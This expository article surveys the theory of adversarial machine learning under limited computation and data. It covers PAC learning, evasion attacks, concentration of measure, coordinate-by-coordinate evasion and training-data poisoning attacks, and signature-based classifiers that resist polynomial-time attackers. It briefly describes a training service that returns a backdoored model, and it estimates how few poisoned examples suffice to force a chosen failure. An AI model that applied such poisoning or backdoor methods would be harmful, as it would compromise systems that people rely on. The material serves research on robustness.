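# Adversarial learning when trainer, defender and attacker have different budgets of computation and data

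## What trainers, defenders and attackers are allowed to spend

Adversarial machine learning is the study of learned models under deliberate attack. The model is usually a classifier, a program that assigns each input to a category. A classifier may label ordinary photographs, e-mails or medical scans almost perfectly and still fail on an input designed to cause an error. Much of the theory assumes an attacker of unlimited power, so a classifier counts as robust only if no such input exists within the attacker's reach. Another line of work, which borrows its methods from cryptography, limits every party's computing time and number of examples. A harmful input may then exist but do no damage, because no attacker has the resources to find it. There may also be a robust classifier that no trainer has the resources to produce.

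The trainer produces a model from examples before any attack takes place. The defender receives inputs that may come from an attacker and must either answer them or flag them as suspicious. The attacker tries to cause wrong answers without being detected.

### Learning from labeled examples

The standard mathematical model of learning is the probably approximately correct (PAC) model, which goes back to Vapnik and Chervonenkis in 1974 and Valiant in 1984. *Near-Optimal Sample Complexity of Deterministic Agnostic PAC Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) illustrates it with medical images. An unknown distribution generates scans, each labeled 1 if it shows a certain abnormality and 0 if it does not. The trainer draws labeled scans from this distribution and outputs a classifier, whose error is the probability that it mislabels a fresh scan from the same distribution. The trainer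 must meet a standard defined by the tolerated error ε and by δ, the probability that an unlucky sample leads to a classifier with error above ε. The confidence is 1 − δ.

A one-dimensional case shows how the number of examples depends on ε and δ. The inputs are points on a line, and the correct label is 1 inside some unknown interval and 0 outside it. The trainer outputs the smallest interval that contains all the examples labeled 1. This interval lies inside the true one, so it can err only near the two ends. At each end of the true interval is a strip that holds a share ε/2 of the data. If the sample includes a point in each strip, the error is at most ε. A single draw misses a given strip with probability 1 − ε/2, so m independent draws all miss it with probability (1 − ε/2)^m, which is at most e^(−εm/2). The probability of missing at least one strip is therefore at most 2e^(−εm/2), and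 this bound falls to δ when m reaches (2/ε) ln(2/δ). For an error of 1% and a confidence of 99%, about 1,060 examples are enough.

Richer classes of classifiers need more examples. The VC dimension measures richness as the size of the largest set of points that the class can label in every possible way. Intervals have VC dimension 2, because they can label two points in all four ways, but no interval contains the outer two of three points and leaves out the middle one. For a class of VC dimension d that contains a perfect classifier, the number of examples that a trainer needs grows as (d + ln(1/δ))/ε. Older algorithms needed an extra factor of ln(1/ε) on the d term, which Hanneke removed in *The Optimal Sample Complexity of PAC Learning* (2015). If the class contains no perfect classifier and the trainer only wants to come within ε of the best one, the denominator becomes ε², as Ben-David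 and colleagues recount, which at ε = 1% means a hundred times as many examples.

None of these counts includes the time it takes to find the classifier. *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly* (Głuch, Nagarajan and colleagues, 2024) includes time in its definition of a learnable task. It models each party as a circuit, a network of elementary logic gates, and measures the party's work by the number of gates, called the size S, which is roughly the running time on a machine without parallel processing. A learning task here is a distribution over pairs, each consisting of a data distribution and a rule for correct answers. The task is learnable at size S if some circuit of that size, given samples, outputs a model with error at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ over the choice of pair.

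Gluch, Goldwasser and Struss (2026) explain in *Does More Compute Make Every Adversarial Attack Transferable?* that the pair must be chosen at random because a designer who knew it in advance could hardwire the answers into the circuit, leaving nothing to learn. All parties therefore know the task but see the particular pair only through samples.

### Attacks at test time

NIST (2025), the US standards agency, distinguishes attacks on the training stage from attacks on the deployment stage, when a finished model processes new inputs. It defines an evasion attack as altering those inputs to change the model's output.

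Most work on evasion lets the attacker change a natural input only slightly, which is called a bounded perturbation. For strings of bits, the change is usually measured by Hamming distance, the number of positions in which two strings differ. A budget of b therefore lets the attacker flip at most b bits. In typical applications, perturbations within the bound do not change the correct answer. For example, altering a few pixels in a scan of a healthy lung does not make the lung diseased, so if the classifier's output changes, the classifier is at fault.

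Real attackers do not always limit themselves to small changes. *Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of spammers who get explicit pictures past image filters with conspicuous tricks, such as a large colored rectangle over the image. The paper therefore lets the attacker submit any input. A classifier that must always answer cannot withstand such an attacker, who needs to find only one mistake and can then submit it repeatedly.

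Allowing the defender to abstain solves this problem. In the interval example, the labels are uncertain only in the two gaps between the outermost training examples labeled 1 and the nearest ones labeled 0. A defender who abstains in those gaps makes no mistakes. If the training sample contains no example labeled 1, the defender has to examine the test inputs as a group. The defender then rejects any dense cluster of test inputs in a stretch without training examples, because such a cluster is suspicious even if each point looks normal by itself.

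In the model of Goldwasser and colleagues, the trainer first produces a classifier. The attacker then picks the test inputs, knowing the classifier, the training data and the correct rule, and having unlimited computing time. The defender then sees the whole unlabeled test set and decides what to reject. The goal is to keep both the rate of errors on test inputs the defender labels and the rate of rejected natural inputs low. For n training examples and n test inputs from an arbitrary second distribution, their algorithm reduces the sum of the two rates to about √(d/n), up to logarithmic factors, and they prove that no algorithm can do substantially better. Ordinary learning achieves about d/n. With d = 2 and n = 20,000, the two expressions come to 1% and 0.01%, which gives a rough sense of how much harder the problem is when test inputs are arbitrary. Their bounds for the fully informed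 attacker have a similar form.

In Gluch and colleagues' setup, the defender answers every input and flags the ones that look adversarial instead of rejecting them. A wrong answer counts as an error even if it is flagged. The defender succeeds against an attacker if it answers that attacker's inputs mostly correctly or flags them at a noticeably different rate from natural inputs.

### Security as a game

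Cryptographers define security through a game between an attacker and a challenger who runs the system honestly. Garg, Jha and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarially Robust Learning Could Leverage Computational Hardness*, carried this format over to classifiers:

1. The challenger draws labeled examples and trains a classifier h.
2. The challenger draws one fresh example, an input x with label y, and gives it to the attacker.
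3. The attacker, who may query h and draw further examples, submits an input x′.

The attacker wins if it produces an altered input x′ that differs from x in at most b bits and h gives x′ a label other than y. It does not win with an altered input if h outputs a special symbol that reports tampering. If the attacker returns x unchanged, any wrong output counts as a win, so the score includes the classifier's ordinary errors. Some researchers compare h(x′) with the correct label of x′ instead of the label of x. The two definitions agree when small changes to x don't change the correct label.

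Security in this game is defined by limits on the attacker's running time and success. The attacker must run in polynomial time, which means at most on the order of n^c steps for some fixed power c. Here n is the input length or the security parameter, a number such as the key length that users increase for more security. Success beyond the classifier's ordinary error must be negligible, which means smaller than 1/n^c for every c once n is large enough. For example, 2^(−n) is negligible and stays below n^(−10) from n = 59 onward, but n^(−10) itself is not negligible. The two limits are compatible because an attacker who repeats a negligible chance polynomially many times still has only a negligible chance. Cryptographers accept this remaining chance because an attacker can always try to guess a key.

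A related game tests whether two distributions of inputs look alike. A sender tosses a coin to choose one of the distributions and draws an input from it, and a distinguisher guesses which distribution the input came from. Blind guessing is right half the time, and the distinguisher's advantage is how much its chance of being right exceeds one half. The two distributions are computationally indistinguishable if every distinguisher within a stated budget has only a tiny advantage. An attacker who wants to avoid being flagged needs inputs whose distribution is indistinguishable, within the defender's budget, from that of normal inputs.

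An attacker with unlimited computation can try every possibility. *Crypto Basics 1* (Moraitaki and Pulling, 2026), notes from an MIT lecture, starts with Claude Shannon's perfect secrecy, which holds even against such an attacker, and moves to computational security because perfect secrecy has limitations. Suppose a sender encrypts a 1,000-bit message with a 128-bit key. Trying all 2¹²⁸ keys gives at most 2¹²⁸ candidate messages out of 2¹⁰⁰⁰, so an unlimited attacker can rule out nearly every message, but the search takes far more computation than a real attacker has.

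Suppose a defense takes n² steps and the attack on it takes 2ⁿ, on machines that run a billion steps per second. The defender's advantage then grows quickly with n. At n = 10, the defense takes 100 steps and the attack 1,024, too few to provide any protection. At n = 50, the defender needs 2,500 steps and the attacker about 13 days. At n = 100, the defender needs 10,000 steps, or ten microseconds, and the attacker about 40 trillion years. If the attacker then gets a machine a thousand times faster, the defender can offset it by raising n from 100 to 110, which takes 12,100 steps instead of 10,000.

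Guarantees of this kind rest on assumptions. The basic one, as Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026), in *Cryptography and Machine Learning*, set out for their students at MIT, is the existence of one-way functions, which are easy to compute and which no polynomial-time algorithm can invert with more than negligible success. A security proof turns any successful attacker into an algorithm that breaks the assumption. NIST describes modern cryptography as often secure in the information-theoretic sense, that is, against unlimited attackers. That description does not fit the tools that matter here, all of which fall to exhaustive search:

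- **Digital signatures.** The holder of a private key can sign messages, and anyone with the matching public key can check the signatures. A polynomial-time attacker cannot sign a new message, even after seeing signatures on others.
- **Public-key encryption.** Anyone can encrypt with the public key, but only the holder of the secret key can decrypt. A polynomial-time party with the public key alone guesses an encrypted bit hardly better than by tossing a coin.
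- **Homomorphic encryption.** A party can compute on encrypted data without decrypting them, and the output is an encryption of the result. Fully homomorphic schemes allow any computation.

### Polynomial time and explicit size

Polynomial time is a coarse measure of computation. It separates n² from 2ⁿ, which is usually what cryptographers need, but not n² from n⁴. If an attacker has S = n⁴ steps and a defender has √S = n², then at n = 1,000, on the same machines as before, the attacker works for about 17 minutes and the defender for a millisecond. Both run in polynomial time, so a theorem about polynomial-time parties doesn't distinguish between their budgets.

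For this reason Głuch and colleagues, in *The Good, the Bad and the Ugly*, state budgets as explicit circuit sizes. They arrive at the rule of thumb that a defender with about T² steps can build a defense against an attacker with T steps whenever such a defense exists under their assumptions. Here the defender uses far more computation than the attacker, the reverse of the cryptographic example.

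The sample budget K is the number of labeled examples that a party may draw. A party's size also limits how many examples it can read, because reading each one takes gates. But a party with a lot of computing power may still have access to very few examples, so data need a separate budget.

### Who holds which budget

Gluch and colleagues specify budgets in the most detail, with separate ones for training, the attack and the answer. The table follows their order of play.

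| Role | When it acts | Size | Samples | What it works from | What it produces |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trainer | First | S_train | K_train | The task and labeled examples | A published model, a published flagging rule and a private string |
| Attacker | Second | S_attack | K_attack | The task, labeled examples, the published model and rule | One or more inputs |
| Defender | Last | S_answer | K_answer | The attacker's inputs, the private string and, in some models, new examples | Answers and flags |

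The attacker in this scheme has white-box access, NIST's term for full knowledge of the system, except that it does not know the private string. That string holds all the random choices behind the flagging rule. For example, if the rule picks one of two checks by a coin toss, the attacker can read both checks but does not know which one will apply. The attacker can also run the published model on trial inputs, though each run uses up some of the attacker's gates. A cap on the number of gates per run therefore limits both how much computation the trainer can build into the model and how much the attacker needs for each trial.

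Varying this order produces different problems. A fixed defense answers using only the published model, whereas an active defense may compute or draw examples after it sees the input. In a transferable attack, the attacker moves first, without seeing any model, and must fool every defender that stays within a given budget. The attacker may also have less access to the model, as in the game of Garg and colleagues, where by default it can only query the classifier. NIST calls this black-box access.

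Who plays each role also varies. In the table, the trainer and the defender are the same party at different times, so the trainer has no reason to sabotage the model. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan describe a university that sends its data to an outside training service and gets back a model with a backdoor, a hidden way to change the model's output by slightly changing the input. The trainer is then the attacker and controls the whole training budget, while the defender is a client who receives a finished model and has to make it safe to use. Data poisoning falls between these cases because, by NIST's definition, the attacker controls part of the training data while someone else trains the model.

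## When limiting the attacker to polynomial time does not help

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Can Adversarially Robust Learning Leverage Computational Hardness?*, proved that for a large family of learning tasks, limiting the attacker to polynomial time does not protect the classifier. In these tasks, inputs follow a product distribution, meaning that their n coordinates are statistically independent. A string of n fair coin tosses is a simple example, but each coordinate may have its own distribution. If the classifier's error rate stays constant as n grows, at 1% for example, a polynomial-time attacker can take a random input, change on the order of √n coordinates, and almost always produce an input that the classifier gets wrong.

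An answer counts as wrong here if it differs from the correct answer for the changed input, and the error region is the set of inputs that the classifier gets wrong. The attacker has black-box access to the classifier, can draw fresh inputs, and can ask for the correct answer on any input. The theorem covers every classifier with the given error rate, so even a trainer with unlimited computation can avoid its conclusion only by lowering that rate.

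### Concentration of measure

The theorem builds on concentration of measure, the fact that in a high-dimensional product distribution, almost all points lie close to any set that is not too small. *Computational Concentration of Measure* (Etesami, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody, 2019) states that, for Hamming distance, if a set has probability at least ε, then all but a fraction δ of random points can be moved into it by changing O(√(n ln(1/(εδ)))) of their n coordinates.

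An example with 10,000 fair bits, using figures calculated for this text, shows where the square root comes from. The number of ones averages 5,000 and has a standard deviation of √n/2, or 50, because the deviations of independent bits largely cancel. Suppose the classifier errs on exactly the inputs with more than 5,116 ones, which are about 1% of all inputs. About 99% of inputs have at least 4,884 ones, so flipping at most 233 of their zeros brings them to 5,117 ones and makes the classifier err. That is 2.3% of the bits, whereas two random inputs differ in about 50%.

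No error region of the same size is harder to reach than the set of inputs with more than 5,116 ones. This set is a Hamming ball, meaning all strings within some distance of a center, which here is the string of all ones. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, use a theorem from the 1960s that Hamming balls have the fewest points near them among sets of the same size. They calculate that raising the error rate from 1% to 99% takes about 2.34√n flips at this input length, and they prove a bound of 3.04√n for every n.

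### Why a nearby error can be hard to find

Concentration of measure guarantees that a nearby error exists but doesn't show where it is. There are more than 10⁴⁷⁸ ways to choose 233 positions out of 10,000. An attacker who knew the error region in the example would turn zeros into ones. An attacker who doesn't know it could flip 233 random positions, but in an input with 5,000 ones the flipped zeros and flipped ones nearly cancel, so the chance of reaching 5,117 ones is less than one in 100 trillion.

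An attacker that tests only nearby inputs gains nothing by adapting its search to earlier results. Until it finds an error, every test gives the same result, so it could have chosen the whole list of tests in advance. Etesami and colleagues prove that such lists fail on some error regions. In their hard case, each bit has a secret weight of +1 or −1, and the errors are the inputs whose weighted sum falls on one side of zero. For many inputs, any list of polynomial length almost certainly misses this region if all its entries are close to the original. An efficient attacker must therefore test inputs far from the original, even though it will submit a close one.

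### The attack, coordinate by coordinate

Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attacker works through the input from the first coordinate to the last and keeps track of one number. This is the chance that the classifier errs if the coordinates processed so far stay as they are and nature redraws all the others. To estimate it, the attacker completes the input at random many times and counts the errors. These random completions are the distant inputs that an efficient search needs. With a threshold τ, the attacker treats each coordinate as follows:

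1. It looks for the value that makes the chance of error highest. If that value raises the chance by at least τ, the attacker uses it.
2. Otherwise, it looks at the original value. If that value lowers the chance by at least τ, the attacker replaces it with the best value found.
3. In all other cases, it keeps the original value.

After the last coordinate, the chance of error is either 1 or 0. It started at μ, the classifier's ordinary error rate. The attacker's replacements do not lower it, apart from small estimation errors. Each coordinate that the attacker leaves alone changes it by less than τ. On average these changes don't lower it either, because random values average out and the attacker has removed the largest drops. To end at 0, the chance would have to drop by μ in total. By Azuma's inequality, a standard bound on sums of such steps, this happens over n steps with probability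 at most e^(−μ²/(2nτ²)). If τ is a small enough fraction of μ/√n, the chance therefore almost always ends at 1.

The same argument bounds the number of changes. Each replacement gains at least about τ compared with leaving the coordinate alone, and the total gain cannot exceed 1 − μ, so the attacker makes at most about (1 − μ)/τ replacements on average. This is on the order of √n for constant μ. In the full theorem, raising the error rate from μ to ρ takes at most (2/μ)·√(n ln(2/(1 − ρ))) changes on average.

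With 10,000 coordinates and a target of 99%, the formula gives 921 changes if the classifier starts at 50% error. If it starts at 1%, the formula gives about 46,000, which is more than the number of coordinates, and it becomes informative only above roughly 212,000 coordinates. The attack can need far fewer changes than the formula gives. In the example with 5,116 ones, setting the first bit to 1 raises the chance of error from 1% to about 1.03%, well above the proof's threshold. An attacker with exact estimates would turn zeros into ones from the start and need roughly 300 flips in all.

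The proven running time is also far from practical. It grows as n¹², which is 10⁴⁸ for 10,000 coordinates, not counting further factors that depend on the error rates. The bound is loose, and a real implementation could be much faster. But even detecting the first bit's effect of 0.03 percentage points takes on the order of a million random completions, each of which requires running the classifier and requesting the correct answer.

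The method comes from research on coin-tossing protocols, in which n parties each send a message and the messages together determine a random bit. In the attack by Kalai, Komargodski and Raz that inspired the theorem, the attacker must choose which parties to corrupt before seeing their messages. It can make the bit almost certain to take one value, but in general it can't choose which value. *A Tight Lower Bound on Adaptively Secure Full-Information Coin Flip* (2020) later showed that on the order of √n corruptions suffice against any protocol, but this attacker can't choose the value either. Such an attack would be useless against a classifier, because it might push inputs toward correct answers. Mahloujifar and Mahmoody's attacker can choose the outcome because it sees each coordinate before deciding whether to change it.

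### Smaller starting errors

Once the starting error falls to around 1/√n, the 2018 theorem's bound on the number of changes the attacker needs reaches n, so the theorem no longer guarantees that a small perturbation is enough. A trainer with enough examples can often achieve an error that low.

Etesami and colleagues closed this gap by having the attacker judge each coordinate by ratios. The attacker replaces a coordinate if the best value would multiply the chance of error by at least e^λ, or if the original value would divide it by at least e^λ. With exact estimates, the chance never reaches 0, however small it was at the start. The proof tracks the logarithm of the chance, which has to rise by ln(1/ε), where ε is the starting error. Each replacement raises the logarithm by at least λ, and each coordinate left alone lowers it by at most λ²/2 on average. Choosing the best λ gives an average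 of at most √(2n ln(1/ε)) changes. Exact estimates are impossible when the chance is tiny, so the polynomial-time version stops if the chance falls too far, which rarely happens. A variant of the attack puts a fixed cap on the number of changes, of the same order of magnitude as concentration of measure guarantees.

The table applies these formulas to 10,000 fair bits and a target error rate of 99% (this text's own calculation).

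| Starting error | Most flips needed for 99% of inputs, hardest region | Average changes, bound of Mahloujifar and Mahmoody | Average changes, bound of Etesami and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 117 | 921 | 118 |
| 1% | 233 | More than 10,000 | 304 |
| 0.0001% | 354 | More than 10,000 | 526 |

Reducing the error from 1% to one in a million therefore raises the bound on changes only from 304 to 526. The attacker also needs more time, which grows polynomially in 1/ε, because errors that rare seldom turn up in random completions. The attack still runs in polynomial time unless the starting error is negligible, a case the theorem does not cover. But to guarantee a negligible error, the trainer would generally need more than polynomially many examples, because the number of examples required for PAC learning grows in proportion to 1/ε.

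In *A Generalisation of the Concentration-of-Measure Phenomenon with Applications to Intersection Problems*, Gillott (2026) studies attackers who can flip only certain combinations of bits. For uniform bits, Gillott proves that almost all inputs still have an error within reach if the permitted combinations are "well-spread", which roughly means that they include most small combinations, whichever bits matter most to the outcome. A rule against flipping one particular bit violates this condition. If the classifier errs exactly when that bit is 0, the attacker can't cause an error on the half of inputs where it is 1. Much like the 2018 attack, the proof goes through the bits one at a time and assigns higher flip probabilities to more influential ones, but it shows only that the errors exist and doesn't bound the time needed to find them.

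### Poisoning the training data

The same attack works on training data if the sequence of m training examples is treated as the input, with each example as one coordinate. The attacker's target event is a failure of the trained model, such as a wrong answer on one chosen input or an overall error above some limit. Trainers usually assume that their examples are drawn independently, so the training set follows a product distribution even if the examples are photographs or sentences whose parts depend on each other. The poisoning theorem therefore needs no assumption about the structure of individual inputs.

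Mahloujifar and Mahmoody prove that a polynomial-time attacker can make a failure of its choice almost certain by replacing on the order of √m of the m training examples, provided that the failure already happens with constant probability over the random training set. The learning algorithm must be deterministic and run in polynomial time. The attacker sees the examples in order and decides whether to replace each one without knowing the later ones. Every replacement is a possible example with its correct label, so checking the labels would not expose the attack. With a million examples and a failure that occurs in 1% of training runs, the improved formula of Etesami and colleagues gives an average of about 3,000 replacements, or 0.3% of the data.

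This attacker has two advantages over many real ones. First, it can choose which examples to replace after seeing them. In earlier polynomial-time attacks, chance determined which examples the attacker could alter, and raising the error on a chosen input to 50% took a constant share of the data. Second, it has enough computation to estimate how each example affects the final model, which requires a full training run for every random completion of the training set. This takes polynomial time if training does, but for a large model it would take far more computation than the training itself. Experiments are needed to determine how much poisoned data it takes to compromise a language model in practice.

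The theorem is compatible with defenses that provably learn well from partly poisoned data. Such defenses limit a model's overall error, and a model with low overall error can still fail on the one input the attacker targets.

### What the theorem leaves open for text and images

The evasion attack depends on the coordinates being independent. Suppose each input is one fair coin toss repeated 10,000 times, so the only natural inputs are all zeros and all ones. A classifier that errs whenever ones are in the majority has an error rate of 50%, but an attacker needs 5,001 flips to turn the all-zeros input into an error. Dependence between coordinates can also protect a classifier against computationally bounded attackers, as in Garg and colleagues' construction, where each input carries a digital signature.

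The words of a text also depend on each other. Both papers extend their attacks to dependent sequences, but in those extensions the attacker changes the sequence as it is generated, and everything after a change is resampled to fit it. For text, the attacker would alter a few words as someone writes, and the writer would continue from the altered version. The finished passage might then have little in common with the one the writer would otherwise have produced. The theorems therefore do not bound the number of edits needed to fool a classifier with an existing passage.

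The choice of distance also matters. For inputs with n independent normally distributed coordinates, concentration of measure guarantees that errors exist within a Euclidean distance that does not grow with n. The polynomial-time attack of Etesami and colleagues guarantees only a distance of about n^(1/4), up to logarithmic factors. A polynomial-time attacker may therefore be weaker than an unlimited one in this setting.

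A more basic difficulty with images is that a distribution with two common classes can't be concentrated at a distance over which the correct label never changes. Suppose half of all scans show a disease, and changing up to b pixels never changes the correct diagnosis. If scans were concentrated at that distance, almost every healthy scan would be within b pixels of a diseased one, which contradicts the assumption. *Adversarial Examples Might be Avoidable* (2023) contains a related theorem for Euclidean distance: a robust classifier can exist only if at least one class has most of its probability in a set of very small volume.

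Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, tested whether real images are like this. They scaled high-resolution images down to several sizes, which changed the number of coordinates but kept the content. As resolution increased, each class occupied an exponentially smaller part of the space of possible images, contrary to the assumptions behind most theorems based on concentration. Yet attacks became easier, in that the smallest distortion needed for a given success rate fell as resolution rose. This held across a range of neural networks, including some designed for robustness. Forcing one particular wrong label took only slightly more distortion than causing any error, and this difference also shrank. The paper leaves open whether the cause is the geometry of the data or the architecture of the networks.

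## A classifier protected by digital signatures

Polynomial-time attacks on product distributions rely on the parts of an input being independent. Garg and colleagues constructed a learning task in which a digital signature makes the parts depend on each other. They proved in 2019 that, if secure signature schemes exist, a classifier for this task withstands every polynomial-time attacker but fails against one with unlimited computation. This was the first proof that limiting the attacker's computation can make a classifier more robust.

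### Computational risk

The proof uses the security game in which a challenger trains a classifier h, and an attacker wins by changing at most b bits of an input x so that h mislabels it without rejecting it. The adversarial risk of h at size s is the highest probability of winning for any attacker of size s. The classifier has computational risk at most R if, for every polynomial s(n), its adversarial risk at size s(n) is at most R plus a negligible amount. Without a limit on s, the adversarial risk measures the risk from unlimited attackers. Neither risk can be lower than the ordinary error rate.

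The negligible term is needed because short keys offer no protection. An attacker limited to n¹⁰ steps can still try all 2ⁿ keys of length n up to about n = 58, so the limit barely constrains the attacker when n is small.

Others can test a claim about computational risk if training the classifier and drawing examples both take polynomial time. Someone who doubts a stated risk of 1% can play the attacker in the game with the challenger, and winning 20 of 100 rounds would be strong evidence against the claim.

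### Signing each input

The construction starts from any accurate but vulnerable classifier h. This classifier errs on a fraction α of natural inputs, and an attacker with unlimited computation can raise the error rate to a much larger β by changing up to b bits of each input.

Whoever generates an example signs the input x with a private key and appends the signature σ, leaving the label unchanged. The new classifier checks σ with the public key, rejects the input if the check fails, and otherwise outputs h(x). If an attacker changes x but not σ, the classifier rejects the input. Finding another valid signature for the same x doesn't change the output. To succeed, the attacker has to change x and sign the result, which a polynomial-time attacker can't do without the private key.

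This simple version has two flaws. First, the classifier needs the public key, but a trainer is supposed to learn from examples alone. If trainers could receive extra information, someone could hand them a robust classifier. Second, nobody without the private key can generate examples.

Garg and colleagues therefore generate a fresh pair of keys for every example and append the public key to the input. The classifier then reads the public key from the input, and anyone can generate examples. But the attacker can now generate a pair of keys, sign an altered x with its own private key, and replace the public key in the input with its own.

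An error-correcting code prevents this replacement by adding redundancy to the public key, so that a decoder can recover the key even if some of the bits are wrong. Suppose the encoded key has n bits and the decoder tolerates errors in a fraction r of them. An attacker who may change at most rn bits of the whole input cannot make the decoder return a different key.

The finished input consists of x, σ and the encoded key. For example, the classifier from the previous section errs on strings of 10,000 bits with more than 5,116 ones. These make up 1% of natural inputs, but 233 well-chosen flips per input raise the error rate to 99%. This example assumes that the attacker's changes don't alter the correct labels. The protected version adds a 512-bit signature and a 256-bit public key, which is encoded in 10,000 bits so that the decoder tolerates 1,000 errors. An attacker who cannot forge signatures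 may flip 1,000 of the 20,512 bits and still wins only about 1% of the time. An unlimited attacker can win 99% of the time with at most 745 flips, 233 in the string and 512 in the signature. Without the signature, a polynomial-time attacker would have needed only about 300.

### Why forging is the only way to win

Suppose a polynomial-time attacker wins a round with an altered input. The attacker stayed within its budget, so the decoder recovered the original public key. The classifier did not reject, so the submitted signature is valid under that key. If the attacker left x alone, the classifier's output is h(x), and the attacker won only because h misclassified x, which happens with probability at most α. If the attacker changed x to x′, it produced a valid signature on a message that the holder of the private key never signed.

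A forger could use such an attacker to break the signature scheme. The forger receives a public key and may request one signature. It draws an input x, requests a signature on x, encodes the public key and passes all three to the attacker, who sees exactly what it would see in the real game. The forger also has to run h and draw examples whenever the attacker asks, which takes polynomial time if h and the base task are efficient. It then submits the attacker's x′ and σ′ as a forgery. If the scheme is secure, the forger succeeds with only negligible probability, so the computational risk is at most α.

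An unlimited attacker looks for the nearest x′ that h gets wrong and then tries every possible signature until one is valid. The attack changes up to b bits of x and up to all ℓ bits of the signature, and succeeds with probability at least β.

To widen the gap as much as possible, Garg and colleagues assume that some one-way functions take exponential time to invert. Signature length then needs to grow only as a power of log n. An unlimited attacker needs only slightly more than b changes, while a polynomial-time attacker gains nothing from rn changes. In the theorem, x keeps its length as n grows, so rn eventually exceeds that length. A polynomial-time attacker can then rewrite all of x and still get only rejections.

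The signature does not make h more accurate on altered inputs. It also does not show who created an input, because every input comes with its own key. An attacker who may change about half of the encoded key, roughly 5,000 bits in the example, can substitute its own key and sign anything. The construction therefore protects only against bounded perturbations, and would not stop the attackers that Goldwasser and colleagues consider, who may submit any input.

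### The role of rejection

A rejected natural input counts as an error, but a rejected altered input counts as a success for the defender. This scoring favors the signature classifier, which rejects x if even one bit changes. An attacker can easily force a rejection, and random noise can cause one too. The theorem thus limits wrong answers but not how often the classifier rejects altered inputs, which is a problem for systems that must always answer, such as a classifier that reads traffic signs in real time.

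The option to reject an input adds little if computation doesn't matter. *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* (2021) shows how to turn a robust classifier that may reject inputs into a robust one that always answers. The resulting classifier is inefficient, however, so rejection may still help a defender with limited computation.

Garg and colleagues also constructed a task for a classifier that always answers. Each input contains an encoded string x, an encoded public key and n copies of a short string σ. The string σ is a valid signature of x if the label is 1, and a random string that fails the signature check if the label is 0. The two labels are equally common. The classifier outputs 1 if at least one copy passes the check, and it makes no errors on natural inputs.

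To turn a 1 into a 0, an attacker has to spoil all n copies, which takes at least n flips and exceeds the budget of rn. To turn a 0 into a 1, the attacker needs only one valid signature, but a polynomial-time attacker cannot produce one. The computational risk is therefore negligible. An attacker with unlimited computation can find a valid signature by exhaustive search and write it over one copy, which takes at most ℓ flips. This attacker succeeds on every input labeled 0, so the risk is one half.

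This second construction has no base task to protect, since the label only indicates whether a signature is valid. The gap also depends on the choice of classifier. A classifier that outputs 1 only if more than half of the copies pass would resist unlimited attackers too, because changing its answer takes at least n/2 flips, which is more than the budget allows.

*Overparameterization from Computational Constraints* (Garg, Jha and colleagues, 2022) avoids rejection in a different way. In its task, the label is a random bit, and the input contains this bit and its signature, encoded with a list-decodable code. When an encoding is too damaged to identify one original message, the decoder returns a short list of candidates. The classifier picks the candidate with a valid signature. A polynomial-time attacker cannot add a second valid candidate, so the classifier always recovers the label. A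 computationally unlimited attacker can forge a signature for the opposite bit and submit a string that lies close to both encodings.

In the 2022 task, a model can also find the label in a second way. Each input contains a disguised copy of the bit, which a model can read only if it has stored a long string shared by all examples. Such a model resists even unlimited attackers, but it needs about as many parameters as the string has bits. This number can be any polynomial, such as the fifth power of the security parameter. Against polynomial-time attackers, a constant number of parameters is enough, so limiting the attacker can also reduce the size of model a defender needs. This result requires only ordinary one-way functions.

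### Tasks on which every efficient learner is vulnerable

The first construction shows that one classifier, h with a signature check, is vulnerable to unlimited attackers, but another classifier for the same task might be robust. A robust classifier must exist if small changes never alter the correct label, because the correct rule is then itself robust.

Garg and colleagues prove a weaker statement about classifiers that a polynomial-time trainer can find. They apply the signature construction to a base task on which accurate models are easy to learn but every efficient trainer produces a vulnerable model. Bubeck and colleagues, and later Degwekar, Nakkiran and Vaikuntanathan (2019) in *Computational Limitations in Robust Classification and Win-Win Results*, had constructed such tasks under cryptographic assumptions.

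The signed task inherits this difficulty because anyone can generate fresh keys. Suppose an efficient trainer could learn the signed task robustly against unlimited attackers. The trainer could then sign each example of the base task with a fresh key and train on the signed examples. To classify a test input of the base task, it would sign the input and run the trained model. This would be an efficient robust method for the base task, but the base task was chosen to have no such method. An efficient trainer can still learn an accurate h and add the signature check, which limits the error rate that polynomial-time attackers can cause to about α.

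Garg and colleagues state that an unlimited attacker defeats every efficiently trained model with probability close to 1. This claim is too strong for tasks with two equally common labels, such as those of Degwekar and colleagues, because a model that always outputs 0 is right half the time whatever the attacker does. These tasks support a risk bound of about one half.

The 2019 proof rules out robustness against unlimited attackers only for the particular classifiers in its constructions and, in the corollary, for those that an efficient trainer can find. Gluch and colleagues describe the result more broadly, as covering tasks on which no classifier is robust against such attackers.

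### From computational robustness to hard problems

The constructions assume that some problems are computationally hard. Garg and colleagues also proved a converse. If a classifier does noticeably better against polynomial-time attackers than against unlimited ones, then NP contains problems that are hard on average. NP is the class of problems whose solutions a polynomial-time algorithm can check, such as satisfiability, which asks for values of true and false that make a given logical formula true.

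Attacking a classifier is a problem of this kind. Finding x′ may be hard, but checking it only requires counting the changed bits and running h. The theorem assumes that training, drawing examples and measuring the distance all take polynomial time. It also assumes that the computational risk is at most α, that the risk from unlimited attackers is at least β, and that the gap ε = β − α is at least one over some polynomial. The proof then builds a generator of hard formulas:

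1. The generator plays the challenger's part of the game. It trains h and draws an example x with label y. It then writes the conditions for a successful attack on x as a logical formula, which a standard translation of programs into logic makes possible. Any solution of the formula is a successful attack. The formula has a solution with probability at least β, but a polynomial-time solver finds one with probability at most about α.
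2. To widen the gap, the generator draws about n/ε² such formulas and combines them into one puzzle, which asks for solutions to a fraction (α + β)/2 of them. By the law of large numbers, the puzzle almost always has a solution.
3. The generator asks for solutions to many independent puzzles at once. A polynomial-time solver fails on each puzzle with probability at least about ε/3, so its chance of solving all of them is negligible.

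The failure rate in the third step follows by contradiction. Suppose a solver fails on less than a fraction ε/3 of the puzzles. An attacker targeting a particular input can hide its formula at a random position among freshly drawn ones. Nothing distinguishes this formula from the others, so the solver solves it with probability at least (α + ε/2) − ε/3 = α + ε/6, which is more than the computational risk allows.

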